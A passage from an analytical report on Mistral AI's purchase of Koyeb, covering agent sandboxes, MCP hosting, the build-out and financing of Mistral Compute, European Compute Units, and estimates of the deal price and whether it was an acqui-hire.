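4. Vibe sends the request to a Mistral model, which runs on GPUs elsewhere. The model decides what to change, and Vibe edits the file in the sandbox.
5. Koyeb returns Vibe's output to the script, with a code that shows whether the command failed.
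6. The script starts the edited application and prints a public web address where the developer can test the greeting. When the developer stops the script, it deletes the sandbox.

The sandbox protects Koyeb's other customers, but it doesn't protect the API key, because any code running inside can read it. A malicious package could send the key to an attacker over the same internet connection that the agent uses to download software. Docker's guide to running Vibe avoids this by keeping the key on the developer's machine and connecting Vibe to Mistral through a proxy, an intermediary program outside the sandbox.

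### Rival sandbox services

Koyeb entered a crowded market. Its *Top Sandbox Platforms for AI Code Execution in 2026* (2026) ranks Koyeb first of five services and lists drawbacks only for the other four, so the rivals' own figures are a better guide to the market.

Daytona says its default sandbox starts in under 90 milliseconds, while Koyeb promised a new one in seconds. But Daytona's default is a container, while Koyeb uses a microVM. Daytona also offers virtual machines that customers can pause and resume. E2B runs its sandboxes in Firecracker microVMs, which isolate them as strongly as Koyeb does. It had also published a guide to using them with Codestral, one of Mistral's coding models.

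Cloudflare made its sandboxes generally available on 13 April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026), while Koyeb's were still in preview in May. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Sandboxes Reach General Availability, Giving AI Agents Persistent Isolated Environments* (2026) reports that Cloudflare charges for active CPU time. This suits coding agents, whose sandboxes are mostly idle while the model is writing. Koyeb instead charges for the whole time the machine is running.

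Some competitors also doubt that sandboxes should be disposable. The hosting company Fly.io offers Sprites, machines that have about eight gigabytes of memory and keep their contents between sessions. According to the developer Simon Willison, Fly.io's Kurt Mackey argues that short-lived sandboxes are a poor fit for coding agents. An agent on a persistent machine doesn't have to reinstall the same packages every time, but a malicious package also stays there until somebody removes it.

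On these figures, Koyeb's sandboxes were competitive but not clearly ahead. Mistral could have rented similar ones elsewhere, but buying Koyeb gave it control of the software, along with the engineers who knew how to run it.

### MCP servers

Many agents also need access to a company's existing systems, such as its customer database or calendar, which MCP servers can provide. A company can build its own server or use a third party's, as Mistral's *MCP Connectors* guide explains. When an AI application connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, describing each one and the inputs it accepts. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the application sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

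DeepWiki, for example, is a public MCP server for exploring software projects. In Mistral's *Connect the dots* (2026), a sample program calls DeepWiki's "read_wiki_structure" tool with a project's name and gets back an outline of the project's documentation.

An ordinary web API also lets one program call another, but every API has its own commands and data formats, so a programmer has to read the documentation and write code for each one. Mistral lists some of the chores involved, such as renewing expired logins and handling results that arrive in several parts. An MCP server often has an ordinary API behind it, so somebody still has to do this work, but they do it once, and any AI application that supports MCP can then use the server.

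Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer. The others need a host that can respond at any time, even if a server gets only a few calls a day. Suppose a company has 100 small servers, each receiving ten short calls spread over the day. If the host uses scale-to-zero and stops each server after five idle minutes, each would run for about 50 minutes a day. At Koyeb's lowest sandbox price, the company would pay about $9 a month for all of them, compared with $260 if they ran continuously. The host could also use the memory freed by sleeping servers for other customers.

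Cold starts are much less of a problem for MCP servers than for large models. MCP servers usually need only a CPU, so they can use Koyeb's fast wake-up, which takes about 200 milliseconds. That would hardly slow down an agent that waits several seconds for its model. But if the AI application keeps a connection open between calls, Koyeb treats the server as active, and the saving from letting it sleep disappears.

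By the end of 2025, Koyeb had released an MCP server that let users manage its platform in plain language. It had also published instructions for hosting other MCP servers, which customers could already run as ordinary applications. When it announced the deal, Koyeb promised to "double down" on serverless features for MCP servers.

### Mistral's agents before and after the deal

Mistral already had products that ran code and connected to tools. It launched its Agents API, a service for building agents, on 27 May 2025. heise online's *Agents API* describes a built-in code interpreter that ran Python in an isolated sandbox, and Willison noted that the service could call MCP servers. In September 2025, Mistral added more than 20 MCP-based connectors to its chatbot, Le Chat, and let users connect other remote MCP servers, according to AlternativeTo's *Mistral AI introduces support for MCP connectors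 and new Memories feature*.

Mistral released the command-line version of Vibe on 9 December 2025 and Vibe 2.0 on 27 January 2026. Vibe ran on the developer's computer, so Mistral still had nowhere in the cloud to run long coding tasks.

Mistral filled that gap in spring 2026 with remote coding agents. According to InfoQ, they work in parallel, each in its own isolated environment. On 28 May, Mistral renamed Le Chat as Vibe and gave the coding agents their own web page (Mistral, *Vibe gets to work*, 2026). The following month, it made its connectors available to the coding agents too, by which time there were more than 60 (Mistral, *Bringing more control over your connectors*, 2026). Later in the year, it added agents with code sandboxes to Studio, its platform for building business applications.

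Mistral's *Sandbox environment* guide explains that each coding session on the web has its own sandbox, which Mistral deletes when the session ends. The agent can download software from the internet, but outsiders cannot connect to the sandbox. Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* guide allows sessions of up to 24 hours and gives paying users 100 sessions a day. Fifty users at that limit would start 5,000 sandboxes a day. A session can wait three hours for the user's reply. Koyeb's method of suspending an idle machine to disk would free its memory during that wait.

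SiliconANGLE did not name the sandboxing feature that Mistral planned to improve with Koyeb's technology, but the code interpreter seems the most likely. The remote agents came about ten weeks after the announcement, so Mistral had probably started work on them before the deal. Mistral's sandbox guide does not mention Koyeb or identify the isolation technology. Koyeb's February tutorial shows only that Vibe works in Koyeb's sandboxes, and Docker's guide shows the same for Docker's.

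## Mistral Compute, the cloud that Koyeb was bought for

At the time of the Koyeb deal, Mistral had been talking publicly about its cloud for eight months but had no outside customers on it. Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud* dates the first ones to March 2026, the month Koyeb's staff were due to start. Mistral had GPUs running near Paris by then, but most of the cloud it wanted Koyeb for was still a plan.

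### The layers of an AI cloud

An AI cloud rents out computing for training and running AI models. It has five layers, and each one depends on those below it.

The bottom layer is a building with cooling and a large electricity connection. Cloud companies give the size of a site in megawatts (MW), because the electricity supply usually limits how many chips they can install. The next layer is the GPUs and the network between them. During training, thousands of GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Above the hardware, scheduling software decides which job runs on which machine. The platform takes a customer's program and keeps it running, as Koyeb's does. The top layer is model services, such as APIs for ready-made models.

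*Mistral Compute* (2025), Mistral AI's launch post of 11 June, offers everything "from bare-metal servers to fully-managed PaaS" (platform as a service). By February 2026, Mistral had made much more progress on some of those layers than on others.

| Layer | What Mistral had in February 2026 | What Koyeb could add |
|---|---|---|
| Site and power | A data centre near Paris, and plans for one in Sweden | Nothing, as it had no data centres of its own |
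| GPUs and network | Nvidia systems doing production work, with newer ones arriving | Experience with chips from several makers |
| Scheduling | An early version of its own software | Software that places programs on machines and scales them with demand |
| Platform | The promise of June 2025 | A working product with billing and monitoring |
| Model services | Its models, API and chatbot | Sandboxes for agents |

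Koyeb had the most to offer Mistral in scheduling and the platform. Mistral already had an "alpha stack", an early test version of its software, live in December 2025, according to its timeline. But its cloud uses Slurm, a scheduler that comes from scientific supercomputing. A researcher might ask Slurm for 512 GPUs for three days. The job waits in a queue until enough GPUs are free, then runs and ends. Koyeb's scheduler handles programs with no planned end, whose load changes from minute to minute. A cloud that both trains and serves models needs both kinds of scheduling.

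Sacra's *Mistral Building Europe's Sovereign Stack* credits the acquisition with adding serverless software and bare metal operations in ten locations. Mistral gained the software and a team that knew how to run servers in ten places, but no new data centres.

Mistral also bought parts of its cloud from other companies. According to StorageReview's *VAST Data Powers Mistral Compute AI Factories on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, software from the storage company VAST Data manages the data that models read and write, for both Mistral's own work and its customers'.

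### Neoclouds and hyperscalers

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. GPUs are one of their many services, and they can use profits from the other services to pay for new data centres. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI. They tend to depend on loans and a few large contracts, so a half-empty data centre hurts them much more.

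The smaller companies can serve customers at least as well as the larger ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that ranks GPU clouds partly on interviews with their users, put CoreWeave alone in its top tier. It put Microsoft's Azure in the second tier and Google and Amazon in the third.

Olivier Sichel, the head of the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, calls Mistral Compute a "European neocloud" in Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). The term describes the GPU rental business well, but Mistral also develops models. It can train them on unrented GPUs, so a shortage of customers costs it less. But when demand is high, its researchers and customers compete for the same GPUs.

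Mistral also still depends on hyperscalers. Until March 2026, it relied on Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave to run its models and give customers access to GPUs, The Next Web (2026) reported. Mistral AI's *Deployment* guide lists Azure, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI among the platforms that offer its models. According to Mistral AI, most of its customers were running the models in their own data centres and cloud environments in August 2026. These customers did not need Mistral Compute to use the models, so it had to attract them in other ways.

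### What customers can rent

Customers who want the most control can rent physical servers from Mistral, with a choice of three Nvidia systems, the GB200, GB300 and B300. The "GB" systems combine Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with its Grace processors, and typically come in racks of 72 closely linked GPUs.

A managed cluster suits a company that wants to train its own model without looking after the hardware. The customer submits jobs through Slurm, and Mistral monitors the GPUs for problems such as overheating and memory errors. Mistral also keeps each customer's network traffic separate and lets customers encrypt stored data with their own keys.

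Customers can build applications in Mistral's Studio or use its Vibe agents, both of which run on Mistral Compute. Mistral AI does not list a general service for hosting any web application, which was Koyeb's main business.

In August 2026, Mistral added Regional Endpoints, which let customers choose whether inference runs in Europe or the United States. Mistral still allows limited transfers of data to subcontractors outside the chosen region. Mistral's own announced sites were all in Europe, so the American option presumably runs on rented machines.

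The Priority Tier, then in public preview, is for customers whose products would fail without the model. It offers them custom limits on how many requests they can send in a given time and a commitment to 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. To meet that commitment when demand peaks, Mistral needs either spare GPUs or software that can quickly take GPUs away from less urgent work. The software is the cheaper option, and Koyeb's experience with scaling is useful for it, although large models are slow to start.

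Mistral also said it would host other developers' open models, beginning with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Although Z.ai competes with Mistral in developing models, Mistral's cloud business can earn money from its GPUs whichever model they run, and customers who come for GLM-5.2 may stay for other services. Mistral quotes the chief executive of Factory, which makes coding agents, on the benefits of running open models under Mistral's regional controls.

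Finally, customers can reserve capacity for years ahead. Much of what they reserve this way does not exist yet.

### From one site to a target of 1 GW

Mistral advertises its progress as "Zero to cloud in under a year", counting from April 2025, when it approved the project and started buying equipment. But it had announced the site two months earlier, according to *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026). The first outside customers arrived 13 months after that announcement, which is still fast. Mistral had help from Eclairion, a French specialist in data centres for densely packed equipment, which built the site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris.

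At the public launch in June 2025, NVIDIA said the first phase would have 18,000 GPUs from its Blackwell and newer Blackwell Ultra generations. The site was to have 40 MW of power. Mistral named ten launch partners, including BNP Paribas, Orange, Thales and the French railway company SNCF. They supported the project but were not yet using the cloud, which took on its first outside customers nine months later.

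The first GB200 racks arrived in July 2025 and the first GB300s in December. The GB200s began production work in February 2026. That month Mistral also announced its first data centre investment outside France, a €1.2 billion project in Borlänge with the Swedish company EcoDataCenter. w.media's *Mistral AI and EcoDataCenter invest €1.2 billion in Swedish AI Data Center* (2026) gives 2027 as the opening date, and heise online's *European AI Autonomy* puts the initial capacity at 23 MW.

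On 30 March, Mistral announced its first debt financing, a loan of $830 million (€722 million) for 13,800 GB300 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Seven banks provided the loan, including BNP Paribas, HSBC and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. The GPUs were to bring Mistral's capacity to 44 MW in the second quarter of 2026. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, described the deal as Europe's first limited recourse financing of GPU infrastructure. In a limited recourse loan, the lenders rely mainly on the project's own income and equipment for repayment and have only a restricted claim on the parent company. If the GPUs earned too little, Mistral's other assets would be largely protected and the banks would be left with used chips, so the banks had to judge how much the GPUs could earn and for how long.

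Borrowers usually put such a project in a separate company, and Mistral has set up companies suited to this. A February 2026 notice in BODACC (2026), France's official bulletin of company announcements, records the creation of Mistral Compute 9, with Arthur Mensch as president and capital of €1. Its stated business includes buying and leasing AI hardware and selling cloud services. In March, a second notice in BODACC (2026) recorded that Mistral Compute Holding had replaced Mensch as president. Judging by its number, Mistral Compute 9 appears to be one of a series of such companies, perhaps one for each site or batch of GPUs. Neither notice connects it to the $830 million loan.

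In May, Mistral announced a 10 MW inference site at Les Ulis, also south of Paris. It was due to open in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026). A few days later, Alsop (2026) reported in *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe* that the data centre company Digital Realty would host a 10 MW Mistral cluster on its Paris South campus. These are probably the same 10 MW. Koyeb's software suits an inference site because it adjusts to changing demand.

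In July, Microsoft made what Microsoft and Mistral (2026) called a multibillion-dollar commitment to use part of Mistral's GPU capacity in Europe. Mistral planned to add thousands of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs. Microsoft was already a Mistral investor and took no new stake, according to Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. Microsoft's cloud customers would be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres.

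Microsoft's deal to rent GPUs from the much smaller Mistral came when chips were scarce and AI developers had begun selling computing to one another. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which made a deal with Anthropic in May. Microsoft and Mistral did not disclose the exact value of their contract or how much computing it covers, so it is hard to tell how much of Mistral's future capacity is left for others.

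Mistral raised €3 billion from shareholders on 8 September 2026, in a round that Samsung Electronics led with the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity. ASML and Nvidia invested again, and Luxembourg was among the new shareholders. Mistral said it would spend the money on research, computing for training, infrastructure and commercial growth. Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Microsoft did not take part and that Mistral expected to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year.

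By then Mistral was aiming for a total capacity of 200 MW by the end of 2027 and up to 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) by 2030.

### Announced, financed, built and in use

Figures for data centres can refer to capacity at different stages. A company can announce capacity as soon as it has a plan. The capacity is financed when investors, lenders or the company itself have committed the money, built when the equipment is installed and has power, and in use only when the GPUs are doing work for the company or its customers. The table gives the furthest stage on record for each part of Mistral's plan.

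| Capacity | Size | Furthest stage on record |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 systems at Bruyères-le-Châtel | Part of the site's 44 MW | In use since February 2026 |
| 13,800 GB300 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel | Part of the site's 44 MW | Financed in March 2026 and at least partly installed |
| Les Ulis | 10 MW | Announced, with opening due by September 2026 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | 23 MW at first | Announced as a €1.2 billion investment, with opening due in 2027 |
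| Vera Rubin GPUs | "Thousands", with no figure in megawatts | Announced in July 2026 alongside Microsoft's commitment |
| The rest of the 1 GW | More than 900 MW, less the Vera Rubin systems | A target for 2030 |

The three sites add up to 77 MW. Mistral would need another 123 MW to meet its 2027 target of 200 MW, and would then have to grow fivefold to reach 1 GW in 2030. Some of the missing capacity may come from a larger project in France and Sweden that the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending institution, was considering financing. The EIB's *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) puts the project's cost at about €3 billion, of which the bank might lend €1 billion. In July 2026 the bank was still appraising the loan, and its board had not approved it.

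Not all of the capacity in use is for rent. The loan for Bruyères-le-Châtel covers GPUs for training both Mistral's own models and its customers', and Mistral has not published how it divides them. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) calls Bruyères-le-Châtel a training site.

### What 1 GW would hold

If 40 MW supplies 18,000 GPUs, the supply works out to about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. That is more than the chip itself uses, because the servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. At the same rate, 1 GW would supply 450,000 GPUs, 25 times as many as in the first phase.

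The real number of GPUs will probably be lower, because Mistral will fill most of the capacity with later generations. If a newer GPU and its share of the other equipment needed 4 kilowatts, 1 GW would supply only 250,000. Each should do more work than a Blackwell GPU, so the number of chips is a poor measure of Mistral's computing capacity. Laurent describes the 44 MW as power for computing equipment, but Mistral does not define its 1 GW target as precisely. If the target included cooling, less power would be left for the GPUs.

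European Business Magazine compared Mistral's 13,800 GB300s with the clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs that American hyperscalers were building. Mistral's plan for 2030 would take it well past the size of the single clusters its largest competitors were building in 2026, though those competitors will also have grown by then.

The March loan comes to about $60,000 per GPU, so 450,000 GPUs would cost roughly $27 billion. The whole September funding round, about $3.5 billion, would pay for only 13% of them. The $27 billion is likely an underestimate, because banks seldom lend the full cost of a project and the buildings are extra. If the Swedish project's €1.2 billion pays only for the first 23 MW, the cost is €52 million per megawatt, or €52 billion for 1 GW. The money may also cover later expansion, which would make the cost per megawatt lower. On either estimate, Mistral cannot build 1 GW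 from its own revenue and will need to borrow much more.

Mistral will also need electricity. Equipment drawing 1 GW all year would use almost 9 terawatt-hours, roughly the annual output of a large nuclear reactor. In July 2026 Mistral urged France to reserve cheap power for European AI companies, arguing that American companies could otherwise buy it and sell AI services based on it at far higher prices (Chang, 2026, *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*). Within a week, Mistral had agreed to supply Microsoft with computing from its French data centres. Mistral earns more from renting out GPUs than France would from selling the electricity alone, but Microsoft can still resell the computing to its own customers.

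### European Compute Units

In August 2026 Mistral introduced European Compute Units (ECUs) so that it could build infrastructure based on committed future demand. A company commits to several years of spending and in return gets access to that infrastructure. The company can use its units for any product on Mistral Compute, so it does not have to decide in advance how to split its spending between bare metal servers and model services.

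The first five companies to sign were ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consulting firm Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* that the commitments last around five years and that customers cannot leave early.

Mistral argues that capacity in Europe is scarce and fragmented, and that no single participant could support projects this large. *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026), a Mistral AI post about a partnership in Saudi Arabia, describes ECUs as a way to make sure "the capacity Europe needs gets built". The economics are plausible. At the Swedish project's cost per megawatt, a 20 MW site would cost about €1 billion. A shipping company that needed 2 MW would not build one for itself, and its order would not persuade a bank to pay for the other 18 MW, but ten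 such companies could fill the site.

In Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), Matt Dunn, a partner at the law firm, says lenders are increasingly willing to finance sites that have power but no customers, particularly in Western Europe, because permits are hard to get and construction takes years. But a site with a grid connection can keep its value for decades, while GPUs lose theirs as faster ones appear. The European Investment Bank cites uncertain demand and the equipment's unknown useful life as reasons European companies have invested too little in AI computing. Long contracts make demand more certain, so they are most useful for financing the GPUs.

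Stanciuc objects that almost none of the planned 1 GW exists, so customers are taking on the risk that Mistral delivers late or not at all. The purpose of selling capacity in advance is to get it built, so its absence is not a flaw in itself. How the contracts share the risk matters more, but Mistral's announcement does not include the price per unit, the total value, the delivery date or what customers receive if a site opens late.

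Even if Mistral builds everything on time, customers who commit for five years risk overpaying, because computing may get cheaper. In November 2025, Koyeb cut its H100 price by 24%. A customer who had fixed the old price for five years would have missed that saving, unless the contract allowed for adjustments. ECUs make it easier to switch products, but Mistral has not said whether their value follows market prices.

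Two of the buyers have reasons to support Mistral besides needing its cloud, which makes the list weaker evidence of demand. ASML led Mistral's 2025 funding round, so it benefits as a shareholder if the cloud succeeds. Caisse des Dépôts is a state institution with a political interest in European computing, and it part-owns Bpifrance, which has lent to Mistral and invested in it. Amadeus, Capgemini and CMA CGM are better evidence of commercial demand. Microsoft's contract is probably larger than any of theirs, but it could leave Mistral dependent on one customer that is also a competitor.

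These customers differ in how much they need software like Koyeb's. Microsoft has its own tools for dividing GPUs among users and scaling programs, so it mainly needs working hardware from Mistral. A travel or shipping company is more likely to want finished services that its staff can use without managing a cluster, and Koyeb's platform could help it use the capacity it has committed to buy.

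## The price, the conditions and whether this was an acqui-hire

Koyeb raised about $8.6 million in two rounds, and Mistral appears to have paid roughly three times that for the company. Neither side announced a price in February 2026, but within about three months outsiders could estimate it from later disclosures.

### Who sold Koyeb

The Paris venture capital firm ISAI led Koyeb's first round, which raised €1.4 million (about $1.6 million) in October 2020. Station F lists Kima Ventures, Plug and Play Ventures and Acecap among the other funds, along with individual investors such as Alexis Lê-Quôc of the monitoring company Datadog and Zachary Smith of Packet, which rented out bare metal servers.

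In November 2023, Koyeb (2023) announced a second round of $7 million, led by Serena, another Paris firm. ISAI and Smith invested again, and the database company MongoDB and Samsung's venture arm, Samsung Next, joined them. Samsung Next's *Why we invested in Koyeb, the next-gen serverless platform* predicted that the serverless market would be worth $30 billion by 2027 and said Koyeb was in a prime position to win a significant share of it. A sale for a few tens of millions in early 2026 was modest by that standard.

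The legal directory Chambers reports that the founders and the financial shareholders, including Serena and ISAI, agreed to sell their shares to Mistral. A share sale changes only who owns the company, so Koyeb would keep its software, its debts and its contracts with customers and staff. Mistral could instead have offered the engineers jobs and paid Koyeb for a licence to its software, but that would have left the investors with a company that had customers and nobody to run the service.

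### How the price came out

French Tech Journal's *Breaking Down Mistral AI's Bargain Acquihire Of Koyeb* draws the terms from disclosures made after the announcement, read alongside Koyeb's earlier filings. In May 2026, French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* gave Koyeb's estimated valuation in the deal as €24.3 million, which was about $29 million at the exchange rate of the time and 3.3 times the money Koyeb had raised. Neither company has announced the figure, and the estimate doesn't show how Mistral divided the payment between cash and shares.

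French company law makes it hard to keep a price secret if the buyer pays partly in its own new shares. The sellers pay for those new shares with their shares in the startup, which the law calls a contribution in kind. An independent auditor normally has to check that the startup shares are worth at least as much as the new ones. The buyer also has to update the capital stated in its articles of association and file the documents with the commercial court registry, where anyone can get a copy. The documents give the number of new shares and their issue price. Multiplying the two gives the value of the stake that the sellers contributed, and dividing that by the fraction of the startup it represents gives a value for the whole company.

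An all-cash purchase leaves much less evidence of the price, because the buyer's capital does not change and the sale contract stays private. The price may then first appear in the buyer's annual accounts, which list its subsidiaries and what it paid for them. The Koyeb estimate appeared too soon to have come from those accounts, so Mistral probably paid at least partly in shares.

Mistral's purchase of Pimento in September 2026 shows why these calculations need care. *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Mistral paid €3.6 million in cash for 48% of the company and issued 244,786 new Mistral shares for the rest, for a total value of €12.7 million. The cash payment implies that the whole company was worth €7.5 million, but the shares, worth €9.1 million for the other 52%, imply a value of €17.5 million. For each percentage point of Pimento, the sellers who took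 shares received 2.3 times as much as those who took cash.

The rise in Mistral's value explains part of the gap. The funding round two weeks earlier had valued Mistral, excluding the new money, at about €18 billion, 54% more than a year before. If Mistral and Pimento had fixed the number of shares at the old price, those shares would have been worth €5.9 million at the time of the agreement and would have valued the whole of Pimento at €11.4 million, still one and a half times the cash price.

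The remaining difference could compensate the sellers for the risk of holding shares in a private company, which they cannot easily sell. Some of the €9.1 million may also be pay for future work at Mistral rather than part of the price for Pimento, since a buyer that wants founders to stay often gives them shares that they lose if they leave early.

Dina also mentions a much lower price of about €3.8 million, reported by the French news site L'Informé. This is close to the cash payment, so L'Informé may have left out the shares.

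Calculating Pimento's value from only one of the two payments would give either €7.5 million or €17.5 million, and neither is what Mistral paid. If Koyeb's sellers also received different terms, the €24.3 million estimate could be well above or below the total they received.

If the estimate is right, it supports the word "bargain". The investors who put in $7 million in 2023 would have needed to own about 24% of Koyeb to get their money back from a $29 million sale. Seed investors often buy around a fifth of a company, which would have brought them a little under $6 million here. Venture investors usually have the right to recover their money before the founders receive anything, so they may have broken even at the founders' expense. Koyeb has not published the size of their stake, but no plausible stake seems large enough to have made the investment very profitable.

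Sellers who took Mistral shares have since done better than those who took cash. If half of the €24.3 million was in shares priced at Mistral's September 2025 valuation, that half was worth almost €19 million a year later, bringing the total to about €31 million. Samsung Next may have missed this gain by taking cash for its Koyeb shares, since Landauro and Howcroft report that Samsung Electronics first invested in Mistral in September 2026, though Reuters may have overlooked a very small earlier holding.

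### The conditions and the closing

Koyeb did not name the conditions for closing the deal. In *Mistral AI Acquiring Koyeb To Advance Buildout Of AI Infrastructure*, Chowdhry (2026) called them "customary", the legal term for standard conditions. These can include approval from a competition authority, but Mistral is very unlikely to have needed it for a company as small as Koyeb.

Merger control rules require companies to notify a competition authority of large deals and wait for clearance. Most of these rules define "large" by the companies' annual sales. The main tests at the time of the deal were as follows.

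| Authority | Combined worldwide sales | Sales of at least two of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| France, general rule | More than €150 million | More than €50 million each in France |
| EU, main rule | More than €5 billion | More than €250 million each in the EU |
| EU, alternative rule | More than €2.5 billion | More than €100 million each in the EU, with further conditions for at least three member states |

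Both conditions in the same row must be met. Mistral's run rate of $400 million, or about €340 million, was far below the €2.5 billion needed under even the alternative EU rule. The EU rules also exempt some deals between companies that do most of their European business in the same country, but this deal would have been too small for that exemption to matter.

Mistral may have met the first French test by itself. To meet the second, Koyeb would have needed more than €50 million of sales in France, or over €3 million for each of its 16 people. Koyeb does not publish its revenue, but a company with sales that high is very unlikely to have sold for less than half its annual sales.

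Rules based on sales can miss important deals, because a startup may be valuable long before it sells much. Germany and Austria therefore also have thresholds based on the deal's price, of €400 million and €200 million respectively. Koyeb's estimated price is far below both.

National authorities can also ask the European Commission to examine a deal too small for the EU rules, but only if their own law lets them review it. The EU's highest court ruled this in 2024, in a case about the American gene-sequencing company Illumina. France therefore could not refer the Koyeb purchase to the Commission.

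The form of payment may explain the conditions better. If Mistral was issuing new shares, an auditor had to examine the contribution and Mistral's shareholders had to authorise the issue, either for this deal or in advance. Both steps can take weeks, which would be enough reason to sign first and complete the deal later.

Neither company appears to have announced a closing date, but the deal most likely closed in the spring of 2026, perhaps as early as March. Koyeb's staff were due to join Mistral that month, and it would have been awkward to move them all before the deal closed. French Tech Journal had a valuation for the deal by mid-May. Later press reports add little evidence of when it closed, because reporters often describe a company as bought as soon as it signs, as SiliconANGLE did with Koyeb on the day of the announcement.

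### What makes a purchase an acqui-hire

An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to hire its staff. The buyer gets people who already work well together, without persuading each of them to leave their employer. It also gets the rights to what they have built, which it may never use.

The word "mainly" makes the definition hard to apply, because almost every buyer of a small software company wants the engineers, who are among the few people who understand the code. The deal was an acqui-hire if Mistral would have paid nearly as much for sixteen cloud engineers with no software or customers. Nobody outside Mistral can know that directly, but five aspects of the deal provide some evidence.

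The price is the weakest evidence on whether this was an acqui-hire. A struggling startup often sells for less than its investors put in, usually to a buyer that wants only the team. Koyeb's estimated price was 3.3 times the money it had raised, so this was not a rescue, but it could still have been an acqui-hire because AI companies pay large sums for people. At the estimated €24.3 million, Mistral paid about €1.5 million for each of 16 staff, or €1.9 million if Techzine is right that there were only 13. That is a lot for an ordinary cloud engineer, but not for a member of a team that has built a cloud together.

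The product gives stronger evidence against an acqui-hire. In a typical acqui-hire, the buyer closes the product within months. Koyeb said its platform would keep running and become part of Mistral Compute, and it was still maintaining its user guide six months later.

Customers kept their accounts and continued to pay Koyeb directly, whereas after an acqui-hire they are often asked to move elsewhere by a certain date. But Mistral probably didn't buy Koyeb for its customers. Koyeb promised that the entire team would work full-time on Mistral Compute, and a buyer that valued the existing business highly would have kept some people on it.

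In one respect, that assignment also suggests this was not an acqui-hire. The engineers were to continue the same kind of work, on a cloud that needed the software they had written, whereas acqui-hired staff more often move to a different subject.

Whether the deal was an acqui-hire should depend on how Mistral used Koyeb's technology, which is also where there is the least public evidence. Chambers reports that Mistral was to integrate the technology and platform along with the teams. But Mistral's guide to its coding sandboxes, the most obvious place to use Koyeb's technology, does not identify the software behind them. If Mistral's engineers rebuilt everything from scratch with Koyeb's staff advising, the deal would look much more like an acqui-hire than it did when the companies announced it.

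On the evidence so far, Mistral bought Koyeb's team and software, and gained its customers as a result. French Tech Journal called the deal an "acquihire", which reflects the importance of the team but understates that of the software, which sixteen equally good engineers would have needed years to rebuild.

A small improvement in how efficiently Mistral uses its GPUs would justify the price. Mistral's loan for its data centre near Paris came to about €52,000 per GPU, so €24.3 million would buy roughly 460 GPUs. The first phase of Mistral Compute was to have 18,000. If Koyeb's scheduling software and engineers increased the useful work done by those GPUs by 2.6%, Mistral would gain as much computing capacity as the same money could have bought. This estimate leaves out salaries, and the improvement would have to be larger if it applied only to the GPUs used for inference. Even so, the purchase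 looks like a small risk for a company spending billions on hardware.

### Mistral's other purchases and a much dearer team

Mistral later bought at least four more companies in 2026. Besides Emmi AI and Pimento, Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages* (2026) lists New Material, a product design specialist, and SkipLabs, which makes programming tools. The table compares the Koyeb deal with others that have a reported price, including one by the Dutch cloud company Nebius.

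| Company bought | Buyer | Staff | Raised before the sale | Reported price | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | Mistral | 16 | $8.6 million | €24.3 million | €1.5 million |
| Emmi AI | Mistral | More than 30 | €15 million | Close to €300 million | Up to €10 million |
| Pimento | Mistral | Not reported | €3 million | €12.7 million | Not known |
| Eigen AI | Nebius | 20 | Not reported | $643 million | $32 million |

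Pimento is the clearest acqui-hire in the table. It made software that turned a company's brief and brand rules into advertisements, and it claimed on its website to have more than 180 brands as customers. Mistral assigned the staff to its assistant Vibe, a different kind of product. According to Dina, someone familiar with the deal told L'Informé that Mistral cared more about the developers' skills than about the customers.

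SkipLabs is similar, although its price is unknown. Its six engineers became a new team at Mistral called Language, which will develop ways for coding agents to check their own work. SkipLabs had an open-source programming framework and a coding agent, but Le Monde Informatique reports that Mistral has not said which products will use the technology, or when. SkipLabs had raised $8 million, almost as much as Koyeb, and had fewer than half as many people.

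Emmi AI cost about twelve times as much as Koyeb. French Tech Journal's sources put the price at close to €300 million in cash and shares, and Kitson gives an estimate of €330 million. Emmi builds models that simulate physical processes such as injection molding, replacing calculations that can take days. Mistral AI said Emmi's more than 30 researchers and engineers would join its Science and Applied AI teams. The team was clearly a large part of the attraction, but Mistral also wanted to combine Emmi's models with its own and sell the result to manufacturers. Staff from both Emmi and Koyeb kept working on the same subjects as before, so "acqui-hire" fits neither deal well.

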